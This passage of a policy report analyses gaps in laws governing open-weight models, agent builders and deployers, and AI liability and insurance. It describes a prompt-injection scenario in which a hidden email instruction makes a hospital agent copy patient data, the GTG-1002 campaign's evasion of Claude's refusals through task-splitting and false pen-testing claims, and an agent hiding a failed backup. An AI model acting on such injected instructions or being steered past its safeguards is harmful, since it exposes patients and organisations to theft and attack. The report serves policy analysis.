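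Berlin's data protection commissioner tried a similar approach in June 2025, reporting DeepSeek's app to Apple and Google as illegal content under the Digital Services Act because of how it sent users' data to China. The companies then had to decide whether to remove it. A regulator could report a model to a hosting site in the same way if the model broke EU law, but a data protection complaint about an app is simpler than a dispute over a model's systemic risk.

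Cloud providers may be more important for the largest models, because few people own enough hardware to run them. Just storing GLM-5's 744 billion parameters at one byte each takes 744 gigabytes of memory, or ten H100 chips with 80 gigabytes each. Renting ten chips at $2 an hour each costs $20 an hour, which an attacker can easily afford, but the attacker has to open an account with a cloud provider. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would cut the number to five chips, and smaller models need far fewer.

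Large American cloud companies already run Chinese models for their customers. Microsoft and Amazon began offering DeepSeek-R1 within weeks of its release in January 2025. Cloud companies can monitor use and suspend accounts, but hosting a model doesn't make them frontier developers. New York's daily fine is loosely worded, and it might seem to apply to a cloud company hosting a model whose foreign developer hasn't filed a disclosure statement. The cloud company could reply that only large frontier developers have to file. No Chinese open-weight model is publicly known to be large enough for this question to arise.

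Businesses and public bodies can also refuse to use a model unless its developer provides documentation and test results. New York's governor banned DeepSeek from state government devices in February 2025, mainly over surveillance and censorship. A ban like this doesn't stop anyone who wants to misuse the weights, but it gives a developer that wants respectable customers a reason to cooperate, whether or not a court can reach the company.

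The Chinese government could restrict access to its developers' models more effectively than any foreign regulator. The Decoder's *China eyes export curbs on its top AI models* reports that officials have discussed limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, including open ones, in meetings that Alibaba and Z.ai attended. Any limits might apply only to future models, which would leave those already released in circulation.

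## Tracing duties on application builders and agent deployers

Most companies that use AI agents didn't train the underlying models. A developer trains a model, an application builder turns it into a product, a deployer runs the product in its own business, and a user gives it instructions. The US state laws put safety duties only on the developer, even though the builder and deployer decide which systems the agent can access.

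### Where each law stops

In AGORA's copy of SB 53, as in New York's law, a developer "deploys" a frontier model by making it available to a third party. A hospital that gives an agent its passwords is the third party, so it hasn't deployed the model in this sense. MultiState (2025) noted that SB 53 differs from bills aimed at businesses that use AI tools with their customers.

| Role | What it controls | State frontier AI laws | EU rules for models | EU rules for high-risk systems |
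|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weights, refusals, access to its own service | Duties if above the compute threshold | Duties | Only if it also supplies the system |
| Application builder | Tools, instructions, approval steps | None | None, unless it significantly modifies the model | Full duties if the product has a high-risk purpose |
| Deployer | Passwords, live systems, supervision | None | None | Lighter duties if the system is high-risk |
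| Private user | Requests | None | None | None |

If a company connected a covered model to a chemical plant's controls, no state frontier AI law would require it to test the agent, keep logs or have a way to stop it. Whether a builder that retrains the model becomes a developer is a separate question. Even California's vetoed SB 1047 would have added duties mainly for computing providers and auditors, according to CSIS, and not for companies that deploy agents.

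The state rules on incidents have the same limit. A model's deception counts as a critical safety incident only if the model deceives its developer. If an agent hides a failed backup from the hospital that runs it, the developer doesn't have to report the deception itself. The developer would have to report any resulting harm if loss of control of the model caused death or injury, or if the harm amounted to a catastrophe. These laws don't require the hospital to report in any of these cases. It could report through the public channel, but California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and only "may" review those from the public. New York has the same rule.

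The New York State Senate's text also preserves a large frontier developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a catastrophe. That is fair, because a careless deployer may well be at fault, but the Act doesn't specify what the deployer should have done.

### One agent built on two models

Suppose a company with twelve employees sells an agent that maintains computers for small American hospitals. The agent reads support requests, logs in to servers with an administrator's password and installs updates. An attacker sends it an email containing a hidden instruction to copy the patient database to an outside address, and the agent does so. This attack is called prompt injection.

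In the first version, the builder uses a large frontier developer's API, an online service through which software sends requests to a model. The email and the agent's proposed commands pass through the developer's systems, where automated filters may detect a problem. The developer can suspend the builder's account, and its safety framework covers the underlying model. But the developer may not know who owns the server or whether the hospital approved the transfer. Some business customers also negotiate contracts under which the developer keeps no record of their requests.

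In the second version, the builder downloads GLM-5 and runs it on rented chips. The agent has the same tools and password, but Z.ai can't see what it does. The model's MIT licence puts no limits on how people use it.

| | Covered developer's API | Downloaded GLM-5 |
|---|---|---|
| State-required safety framework for the model | Yes | No |
| Outside monitoring of the agent's requests | By the developer, depending on the contract | None, unless the builder arranges it |
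| Restrictions on use | The developer's terms | None in the licence |
| Who can stop the agent | Developer, builder or hospital | Builder or hospital, or the cloud company by closing the account |
| Duty to report this theft under state frontier AI laws | No | No |
| Hospital's duties under health privacy law | Yes | Yes |

Neither version triggers a report, because the theft injures nobody and falls far short of the laws' definition of a catastrophe. The second version isn't always more dangerous. The builder can keep complete logs, and patient data doesn't have to go to another AI company, but it is up to the builder to take these precautions.

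The builder could also rent GLM-5 through a cloud company's model service, which would bring back some monitoring and terms of use. But Ansari warns that rules relying only on large cloud providers would leave other uses of open-weight models ungoverned.

### What Anthropic could see in the GTG-1002 campaign

A developer that hosts its model can sometimes catch a dangerous agent that somebody else has built. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an example from September 2025. Anthropic calls the attackers GTG-1002 and has high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored them. The attackers built their own software around Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and used it to attack about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. They broke into a small number of these.

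Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people chose the targets and made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign. The attackers got past the model's refusals by dividing the work into harmless-looking tasks and claiming to be testing a client's defences. Monitoring individual requests may not be enough, so a developer has a better chance of recognising an attack if it can see many requests together. At its peak, this campaign made thousands of requests, often several per second.

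After noticing the activity, Anthropic spent ten days working out its extent. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where appropriate and worked with the authorities. It could do this because the attackers were using its servers. But some of the attacks had already succeeded, and Anthropic could see only the group's use of Claude, not of any other models.

Even if SB 53 had been in force, it probably wouldn't have required Anthropic to report the campaign. Anthropic reported no stolen model weights, deaths or billion-dollar losses. The law covers models that deceive their developers, but in this case the attackers deceived the model. Anthropic's monitoring was also voluntary, because the law doesn't require developers to monitor customers for ordinary hacking.

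Attackers could probably attempt a similar campaign today with a downloaded model, because DeepSeek V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was released after the original campaign, on AISI's short hacking tasks. The targets might still detect the intrusion, but the model's developer would have no account to ban.

Anthropic's report describes its own product, and outsiders can't check much of it. The 80% to 90% figure measures the AI's share of the work, not how well it performed. Claude sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

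### Agents under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act has separate rules for AI systems, which include products built on models. These rules can apply to a small builder using a model trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, because they depend on what the system is for. The Act has no category for agents, so an agent is high-risk only if its purpose fits an existing category.

A system can be high-risk because it is meant for a sensitive use listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring, education, policing or the safe operation of critical infrastructure. It can also be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that already needs an outside safety assessment under EU law.

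The Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed both sets of duties. The Commission had proposed a delay because the technical standards companies would use to comply weren't ready. The table gives the new dates.

| What the agent does | Likely status | High-risk duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks job applicants | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Decides whether people qualify for consumer loans | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
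| Controls safety equipment on an electricity network | High-risk | 2 December 2027 |
| Works as a safety component of a medical device that needs outside assessment | High-risk | 2 August 2028 |
| Installs updates on a company's servers | Usually not high-risk | – |
| Searches a network for security flaws | Usually not high-risk | – |
| Manages email, files and payments for any business | Depends on its stated purpose and use | 2 December 2027 if used for hiring, for example |

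The builder of a high-risk agent will have to manage its risks, document it, design it for human oversight and make it keep logs. The deployer must follow the builder's instructions, assign competent people to supervise the agent, monitor it and normally keep its logs for at least six months. These would be sensible precautions for the hospital maintenance agent too, but the Act wouldn't require them because maintaining computers isn't a high-risk purpose. Under one of its recitals, components used solely for cybersecurity don't count as safety components of critical infrastructure.

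General-purpose agents are harder to classify because the Act classifies a system by the purpose its builder intended. A builder can state in its instructions that customers mustn't use its agent for hiring. If a deployer uses it for hiring anyway, the deployer may become the system's provider and take on a provider's full duties. That rule stops deployers from escaping the Act by misusing a general product, but it also means a small business could take on those duties by typing a new instruction into an agent it already uses.

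The delay leaves another gap, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is generally exempt unless its design later changes significantly. Builders update agents often, so many agents will probably lose this exemption, but it isn't clear how large an update must be to end it. Some other rules already apply. Since August 2026, for example, an agent that deals directly with people has generally had to be designed so that those people know it is AI.

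### Criminal law, consumer protection and sector rules

Computer-crime law covers anyone who deliberately uses an agent to break into a system, whatever the model's size. The main American statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, prohibits intentional access to a computer without authorisation. It would apply to an attacker like GTG-1002 using a downloaded model, although a foreign state's hackers are hard to catch.

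The law is less useful for accidents. If the hospital's agent accesses another company's server by mistake, prosecutors would have trouble showing that the builder or hospital intended it. It can also be unclear whose permission an agent needs. Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity in November 2025 over an agent that shopped through customers' Amazon accounts. The customers had given permission, but Amazon argued that Perplexity needed Amazon's permission as well.

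Consumer protection law can apply to builders that mislead their customers. If a builder advertises that its agent always asks before making a payment, and the agent doesn't, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can treat the claim as deceptive. The FTC can also act against unfair practices, including some cases of poor data security. But it usually acts after something has gone wrong, and it doesn't approve agents before companies use them.

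Sector rules are more specific. American health privacy law requires the hospital to limit access to electronic patient records and to record activity in the systems that hold them. Because the builder handles those records for the hospital, many of the same security duties apply to it directly. New York's financial regulations require banks and insurers to limit access to sensitive data and to report many cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours. These duties don't depend on who trained the model or how much compute the training took.

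A shop or law firm that gave the same agent an administrator's password might have no comparable regulator. Even in a heavily regulated industry, existing rules may fit agents poorly. Biometric Update's *US Senator's draft legislation targets privacy, safety of AI agents* reports that Senator Mark Warner has pressed the Treasury to develop clearer rules for agents that can use bank accounts and payment tools.

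### Duties passed down by contract

A developer can pass some safety duties to builders through its terms of service. The terms may prohibit hacking, require human supervision for some uses and make the builder impose the same restrictions on its customers. The state laws require a frontier developer to publish general restrictions on a model's use when it releases the model, but don't require it to enforce them.

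Developers also have reasons to ask builders for information. In New York, a developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning enough to reasonably believe that it occurred. If the builder says nothing, the developer may not find out for weeks. A contract could require the builder to tell the developer about an incident within a day and keep the logs the developer needs to investigate.

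Tam, of the law firm Baker McKenzie, advises companies that use AI to check their contracts with developers for new safety and reporting terms. He also suggests limiting what their systems can do and having a way to suspend them. A hospital should ask the application builder for the same protections, because the hospital may have no contract with the model's developer.

Contracts can also specify who pays if something goes wrong. A developer might require the builder to cover its losses, but a company with twelve employees probably couldn't pay for a major incident. The developer might also be slow to suspend a customer that brings in a lot of money. A regulator can't enforce these private terms simply because a company broke them. The builder that downloaded GLM-5 has no agreement with the developer beyond the licence, which requires little more than keeping the copyright notice.

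### The case for guidance and upstream duties first

*On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) recommends caution about direct rules for builders. It defines a downstream developer as anyone who modifies another developer's model, including by adding scaffolding. The company selling the hospital agent would therefore count, but the hospital wouldn't if it used the product as supplied.

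They worry mainly about how many companies such rules could affect. More than 1,000 organisations used Microsoft's service for building on OpenAI models in early 2023, and more than 18,000 did by the end of that year. A regulator would struggle to supervise all of them, and small companies would find compliance hardest. Builders may also lack the information they need to assess a model they didn't train. Williams and colleagues found surprisingly few confirmed cases of modified models causing harm, though it is difficult to prove that a modification caused the harm.

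They would start with voluntary guidance for both developers and builders. Any law for model developers should then require them to consider how others might modify their models. A developer might have to test a model with common agent tools, monitor customers or vet those who want to make major changes to it. Governments would meanwhile watch for harm and add duties for some builders if these measures weren't enough.

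In their sketch, those later duties would apply only if the original model is already regulated and the builder either has knowingly altered its safeguards in a significant way or has another reason to think its changes could create unacceptable risk. The builder would then have to register with a regulator and show that it hadn't raised the risk to an unacceptable level or had taken effective steps to reduce it.

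This plan would work reasonably well for an agent built on a covered developer's API, because the developer has the staff to test the model and can monitor how builders use it. But Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many upstream duties would be impractical for open models. Developers required to police their customers might also collect more private data or ban useful modifications.

The first condition matters most for the coverage gap because it would leave out an agent built on a model below the thresholds, however much damage the agent could do. This is deliberate, since the proposal is meant to reinforce existing rules, not extend them to new models. The proposal was also written before the 2026 tests showed how well open-weight models could hack.

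### The case for direct duties on powerful agents

A deployer controls things that the model's developer can't. It chooses the agent's passwords, decides which actions need a person's approval and can disconnect the agent from its systems. In the hospital example, requiring approval before the agent sent data outside the hospital might have prevented the theft, whichever model the agent used.

Better controls around the model could also have limited the damage in two incidents in July 2026. *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI had "intentionally not enabled" safeguards in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Anthropic's models attacked three companies after a misunderstanding with a testing partner left a test environment connected to the internet. But both incidents arose from tests by major developers, so they support stricter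 rules for those developers more directly than rules for every business that uses an agent.

A law could limit direct duties to agents that can do serious damage without a person's approval, such as those that can change critical systems, move large sums or reach other organisations' computers. It could require their deployers to restrict permissions, keep secure logs and maintain a tested way to stop the agent. An agent that only drafts emails would be exempt. The same rules would apply whether an agent used GLM-5 or a covered model.

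The hard part is defining approval. A company might avoid the duties by having an employee approve every action, even if that employee approves hundreds an hour without reading them. A law that required careful approval of every action would remove much of the reason for using an agent. GTG-1002's operators would have ignored these duties, so the duties would mainly help prevent accidents and stop outsiders from hijacking legitimate agents.

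Guidance is still a sensible start for most builders. But for the most powerful agents, it makes less sense to wait for upstream duties to prove inadequate, because those duties don't cover models below the thresholds. Logging and a working stop control also cost much less than the model evaluations that Williams and colleagues worry small companies couldn't perform.

### Proposals in Congress

Members of Congress proposed several bills in 2026 that deal with agents or the models behind them. The Stop Rogue AI Act, described in Sabin's *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (2026), comes closest to setting duties for deployers. It would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) a year to write standards for organisations that run agents. The standards would cover testing, a continuously updated list of all an organisation's agents, and logs that nobody can secretly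 alter. They are also meant to help organisations shut down dangerous agents, according to IANS's *US lawmakers seek controls on rogue AI* (2026).

The standards would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for new federal contracts to meet them. The hospital agent's builder could therefore ignore them unless it wanted a new federal contract or its customers insisted on them. Several security companies support the bill, perhaps partly because they sell products that would help others comply.

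Warner's AI AGENT Act covers a narrower set of agents. *Senator Warner Makes a First Foray into Agentic AI Regulation* (Goodman, 2026) describes the discussion draft, which would require consumer agents to act in their users' interests and require large platforms to give independent agents access. CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says* reports that it would also create a federal registry of trusted agents. The draft would help a shopper whose agent secretly favours a retailer, but it isn't designed for an agent that maintains hospital servers.

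| Proposal | Main target | What it would do |
|---|---|---|
| AI AGENT Act, draft of June 2026 | Consumer agents and platforms with over 50 million US customers | Duties to users; access for independent agents |
| Secure AI Development Act, July 2026 | Frontier models | Testing before release; voluntary incident reports |
| AI Kill Switch Act, July 2026 | Developers of the most powerful systems | Government power to order a shutdown or slowdown |
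| Stop Rogue AI Act, September 2026 | Organisations that run agents | Security standards, voluntary for most |
| Senator Josh Hawley's planned bill | Technology companies | Liability for attacks by AI agents |

Hawley promoted his plan at a Senate hearing on 30 September, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026). Warner and two other Democratic senators introduced another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. None of the federal proposals for mandatory safety rules that Tam reviewed had become law by late November.

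## Using liability law where no safety statute applies

Tort law makes people and companies pay for harm they wrongfully cause others. It has no compute threshold or revenue test, so a developer with ten employees can face a claim just as OpenAI can. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that in the US this liability exists unless a statute removes it, and that no statute protects software in general.

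Lawyers disagree about how much AI safety should depend on lawsuits. Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung see tort law mainly as a way to fill the gap until governments regulate frontier developers properly. Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that it should be the main tool because it directly addresses the core policy problem. For developers below the thresholds, tort law may have to fill the gap for a long time.

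Suppose a company with ten employees trains a model using 5 × 10^24 operations and publishes the weights for free. A criminal downloads the model, removes its refusals and uses it to break into an American hospital's network. The hospital's computer systems are down for a week, it loses $8 million in income, and a patient dies because treatment comes too late. The patient's family and the hospital both want to sue the developer.

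### Duty and breach

The family first has to show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care, which is probably the easiest step. An article in Lawfare explains that companies have a general duty to take reasonable care not to injure people or damage their property. They owe this duty to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, so it doesn't matter that the patient had no contract with the developer.

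The hospital has a weaker claim, because American courts generally don't allow negligence claims for purely financial losses. *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) argues that courts should extend the duty of care to some economic and emotional injuries if a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. Whether that would include a model following a criminal's instructions is debatable.

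Next, the family must prove breach, meaning the developer took less care than a reasonable developer would have. Courts often compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it would probably have prevented. The family could argue that the developer should have tested the model's hacking ability before release, or kept the weights private once it knew the results.

This may be hard to prove because the family might not see the developer's records until discovery, when each side has to hand over relevant documents. If the developer never tested the model, it has no alarming results to hand over. Failing to test could itself be negligent, but the family would have to show what a test would have found.

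Ramakrishnan expects the threat of liability to discourage developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. He defends negligence as the main basis for claims against AI developers, but concludes that society also needs pre-release regulation in which government or neutral experts check developers' work.

He also suggests a "malfunction" rule. If a model acted much like someone committing an intentional tort or crime, or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect, a jury could hear the case without further proof of carelessness. The rule would help the victim if an agent attacked their computer on its own initiative. It would help the patient's family less, because the model did what its user wanted.

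### Causation through a criminal

When a model's weights have been released openly, causation is the hardest part of the claim to prove. The family has to prove that the patient would probably have lived if the developer had taken proper care. The developer can reply that the criminal would have used another model. In 2026 several open-weight models had similar hacking ability, so this could be a strong defence.

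The family may not even be able to prove which model the criminal used. Anthropic could trace the GTG-1002 attackers' use of Claude on its own servers, but a developer has no such records when someone runs a downloaded copy. Unless the police seize the criminal's computer, the family may have little evidence.

Another problem is that courts sometimes treat a deliberate crime as a superseding cause, which breaks the legal connection between the original carelessness and the injury. They are less likely to do so if the crime was the very risk that made the original conduct careless. For example, a locksmith who leaves a customer's keys on the pavement can't easily avoid liability by blaming the burglar. But a court may see a general-purpose model differently, because most people use it legally and in this case the criminal also altered it.

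A 2024 RAND report by Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, quoted in *AI Liability* (2024), treats AI developers' liability for enabling misuse as uncertain and compares it with that of gun makers. In 2005 Congress gave gun makers broad protection from lawsuits over criminal misuse. It hasn't given AI developers similar protection, so courts would have to decide whether they are liable from general legal principles.

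The family may find it fairly easy to argue that the developer was careless to publish the model's weights, because people remove refusals from open-weight models so often that the developer can hardly call this unforeseeable. But the family may still be unable to prove that publication caused the death.

### Whether a model is a "product"

Under strict product liability, the family would have less to prove about carelessness. A maker is liable for injuries from a defective product even if it took reasonable care, although in many states the test for a defective design involves comparing costs and benefits. Software developers have traditionally argued that they provide a service or information, not a product.

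The leading AI case is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a Character.AI chatbot, died by suicide. According to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*, Character.AI argued that software isn't a tangible good. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let the product liability claim proceed. According to Winston & Strawn, the court treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it.

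The court also let the claims against Google continue. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* quotes the judge as saying the allegations supported the theory that Google "substantially participated" in integrating its models into the app. Google denied creating, designing or managing the app. AI Laws' *What the Megan Garcia case tells us about AI Liability* reads the ruling as support for treating a model developer as the maker of a component. This could matter to a small developer whose model is used in another company's product, but publishing weights involves much less participation than Garcia alleged on Google's part.

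The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, and the court dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The May 2025 order was only an early ruling by a trial court, so other judges don't have to follow it. Settlements often keep courts from setting stronger precedents. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) notes that very few tort cases reach trial, so most give later courts no guidance. Similar suits against OpenAI were still pending when Fortune (2026) reported on the settlements, and OpenAI had denied that its products were responsible for one of the deaths.

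These cases involve people who died after using a chatbot, so they are only a partial guide to cases where a criminal uses a model to harm strangers. It is also less clear whether someone "sold" a free file than whether a company marketed an app. Ramakrishnan argues in the ALI Adviser that only negligence is broad enough to cover open-source release, poor security for model weights, and models used internally.

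The developer's licence wouldn't necessarily protect the developer from a claim by the family. The MIT licence that Z.ai used for GLM-5, for example, includes a disclaimer of liability, but the patient never accepted a licence.

### A defendant that cannot pay

A plaintiff who wins in court recovers little if the developer has no money. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the full amount a court orders. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) showed that being judgment-proof also affects how much care a company takes beforehand. A company with $50 million in assets loses the same $50 million whether it causes $50 million or $1 billion of harm.

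Suppose the company has a 1% chance of causing $1 billion of harm in a year:

expected harm = 0.01 × $1 billion = $10 million

expected payment = 0.01 × $50 million = $0.5 million

The company's financial incentive to prevent the accident is therefore only a twentieth of what it should be. A precaution that halved the risk would prevent $5 million of expected harm but save the company only $250,000. If the precaution cost $1 million, the company would lose money by taking it, although society as a whole would be $4 million better off.

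| Company's assets | Expected payment | Share of expected harm |
|---|---|---|
| $5 million | $50,000 | 0.5% |
| $50 million | $500,000 | 5% |
| $500 million | $5 million | 50% |
| $1 billion | $10 million | 100% |

The incentive from liability depends on how much a company has to lose, while the state laws assign their heavier duties by revenue. A laboratory with $1 billion in the bank and no sales has only the lighter duties, but it has a lot to lose in court until it spends the money. A small developer with few assets also escapes the heavier duties, and it has the weakest incentive from liability. Even the largest companies would be unable to pay the full damages after a big enough catastrophe.

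Shavell identified two problems. A company may take too little care, and it may do something too risky to do at all. He found the first problem less severe under negligence than under strict liability, because a careful company owes nothing under a negligence rule. To see why, suppose the same company can cut its risk from 1% to 0.2% for $450,000.

| | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
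|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | $10 million | $2 million |
| Company's expected cost under strict liability | $500,000 | $550,000 |
| Company's expected cost under negligence | $500,000 | $450,000 |

Under strict liability, the company pays if an accident happens even if it took the precaution, so it saves money by skipping it. Under negligence, it saves $50,000 by taking the precaution, assuming victims can prove it if the company doesn't. If they could prove it only half the time, the company's expected cost without the precaution would fall to $250,000, and it would skip the precaution under either rule. It would also do so if the precaution cost $2 million, even though the precaution would prevent $8 million of expected harm.

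Victims can try to sue a richer defendant, such as a parent company or a business that built the model into its product. Shavell supports extending liability to related companies that have assets of their own and can control the risk. The patient's family might sue the hospital for poor security. But if an independent developer gives away its weights, there may be no richer company with much control over how people use them.

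### Punitive damages for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil argues that most of the expected harm from AI comes from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate. He therefore proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. If a smaller accident showed that a developer had taken that risk, a court could add punitive damages.

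This could help with small developers if near misses are more common than catastrophes. Suppose the company with $50 million also has a 10% chance of a near miss, and a court would take all $50 million if one occurred. Its expected payment for near misses would be $5 million, ten times its expected payment for the catastrophe.

Constitutional limits could greatly reduce that figure. The Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages of ten or more times the victim's compensation will rarely satisfy due process. If a near miss caused $2 million of harm, punitive damages would therefore normally be limited to about $18 million. Compensation and punitive damages would then total $20 million, which would lower the company's expected payment for near misses to $2 million.

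Trout's *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) raises the due process objection and adds that courts have never used punitive damages this way. The proposal would require a major change across tort law. Trout also doubts that the awards would make clear to developers which precautions to take, because judges and juries would have to estimate how closely a small accident was related to a much larger risk.

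Developers might also prevent the near misses without making a catastrophe less likely. A company could stop an agent from making small, visible mistakes but do nothing about its ability to cause serious damage. Weil acknowledges this problem in a discussion of *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*. He would base punitive damages largely on how much preventing the smaller harm also reduces the risk of catastrophe, but a jury would find that hard to estimate.

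Chen and colleagues used an economic model to study AI products that can harm third parties. In the model, making companies pay more than the actual harm in ordinary accidents can reduce excessive autonomy and make society better off. But if companies can do research aimed specifically at extreme risks, liability can't produce the best result, and direct regulation can do better.

### Compulsory insurance

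A government could require a developer to buy liability insurance before releasing a model. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) explains how this could restore some of the missing incentive. At a 1% risk, $500 million of coverage would cost our company $5 million a year, if we ignore the insurer's own costs. If the precaution cut the risk to 0.2%, the premium would fall to $1 million. The company would save $4 million a year, so the precaution would be worth buying at $450,000, or even at $2 million.

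Requiring liability insurance only works if the insurer can check the company's precautions and adjust the premium. Shavell found that if the insurer can't, insurance may make the company less careful, because the insurer pays for the accident and the premium stays the same. Requiring the company to hold a minimum amount of assets may then be better. Either rule could also exclude companies whose work is worth the risk but who can't afford the premium or raise enough capital.

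Open weights make insurance harder to arrange. An insurer could require tests before release, but it couldn't monitor everyone who used the model afterward. The risk would also continue after a one-year policy ended. An insurer might have to charge upfront for many years of possible misuse, which would be expensive for a developer that gives its model away.

Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurers can reduce harm if their efforts to prevent accidents outweigh the carelessness that coverage encourages. Insurers could audit companies, refuse risky customers and pay for safety research. He expects this to work best for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than the company's customers, because ordinary competition gives companies little reason to prevent them.

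Trout works for an AI insurance company, although he reports that it didn't fund the research. He recommends requiring a few major developers to insure against catastrophic risk, preferably through an insurer they own together. He would not let a company insure itself through its own subsidiary. This requirement could help with the largest companies, but it would leave out small developers for much the same reason the state laws do.

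An insurance requirement based on what a model can do would better address the gap left by laws written for the largest developers. Harvard College (2026) describes a talk in which Weil planned to propose insurance requirements that rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. A small developer with a powerful hacking model would then need more insurance than a large one with a harmless model. But someone would have to test the models, and insurers would have to price a risk with almost no history of claims.

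Uncertain liability can also make insurance unavailable. Ball describes how vaccine makers, childcare providers and many others in the US found insurance unaffordable or impossible to buy in the 1980s. In a 2024 paper on uninsurable risks, Trout discusses having the government act as insurer of last resort and charge premiums based on risk. If it set premiums too low, taxpayers would bear some of the cost.

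### Strict liability

Under strict liability, the developer would pay for the harm its model caused even if it had taken reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares frontier AI development to using dynamite or keeping a tiger, which are dangerous even when done carefully. Victims wouldn't have to identify which safety test the developer should have run, which would help greatly if the developer had kept poor records.

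Strict liability wouldn't solve the main difficulty with downloaded models, because victims would still have to prove causation. It could also discourage useful work. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence takes better account of benefits that a developer can't charge for. If a free model helps a thousand hospitals and a criminal uses it to attack one, strict liability would make the developer pay for the attack even though it earned nothing from the benefits. As the earlier calculation shows, a company with few assets may also take less care under strict liability than under negligence.

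Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, suggests liability rules based on those for nuclear power. Frontier developers would be strictly liable for events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Only they would be liable, up to a limit, and they would have to buy insurance. Victims would know whom to sue, but a careless application builder wouldn't have to pay them. Victims wouldn't be compensated for losses above the limit unless the government helped.

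### The EU's new product liability rules

EU Directive 2024/2853 defines software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people download it or use it online. The directive covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026. A developer can be liable for a defective product even if it was not careless, however large it is and however much compute it used for training. The EU sets no cap on total compensation.

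Only individuals can claim under the directive. They can claim for death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to personal property and loss of personal data. In the hospital example, the patient's family might have a claim, but the hospital couldn't use the directive to recover its lost income. The family would still have to show that the model was less safe than people are entitled to expect, which is hard to judge when a criminal has deliberately changed the model.

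The directive makes it easier for victims to prove their claims. A court can order a company to disclose documents once the victim has presented a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the victim shows that it is likely. The company can challenge these presumptions.

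Free and open-source software is exempt if its developer supplies it outside a commercial activity. A university that publishes a research model would probably qualify, but a company that gives away weights to attract customers to its paid service might not. If a business builds exempt software into a commercial product and a defect in that software harms someone, the victim can sue the business but not the software's original developer.

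Under the EU's Product Liability Directive, a company that substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can become liable as the new maker. This rule is separate from the European Commission's one-third compute test for model providers, so a small amount of fine-tuning could make a company liable under the directive without giving it a provider's duties under the AI Act. If the maker is outside the EU, victims can also claim against its importer or authorised representative in the EU.

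The Commission also proposed an AI liability directive in 2022. It would have covered fault-based claims and let courts sometimes presume that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it later did so. A hospital suing for financial losses therefore has to rely on national law, which varies between member states.

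### American bills and liability shields

Some US bills would expand liability, and others would limit it. AI Standard of Care's *AI Product Liability* describes the AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill, as the first federal bill to classify AI systems explicitly as products. The bill would let people sue in federal court over AI-related harm, but they might still struggle to prove who used an open-weight model or to collect money from a small developer.

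Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, also from 2025, would protect developers from some claims over mistakes that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use AI in their work. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about the model's design and limits, and it would still be liable for recklessness. The bill wouldn't protect the developer in the hospital example, because the criminal wasn't using the model as a professional.

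Under California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system can't avoid liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The company can still argue that it didn't cause the harm or couldn't have foreseen it. The law has no compute threshold, so it applies to small developers and to businesses that deploy agents.

### What California's SB 813 enacted

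SB 813 began as a much stronger liability shield than the law Governor Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. An earlier version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let private organisations certify models and required courts to presume that the developer of a certified model had used reasonable care. Victims could have challenged that presumption but would have started at a disadvantage.

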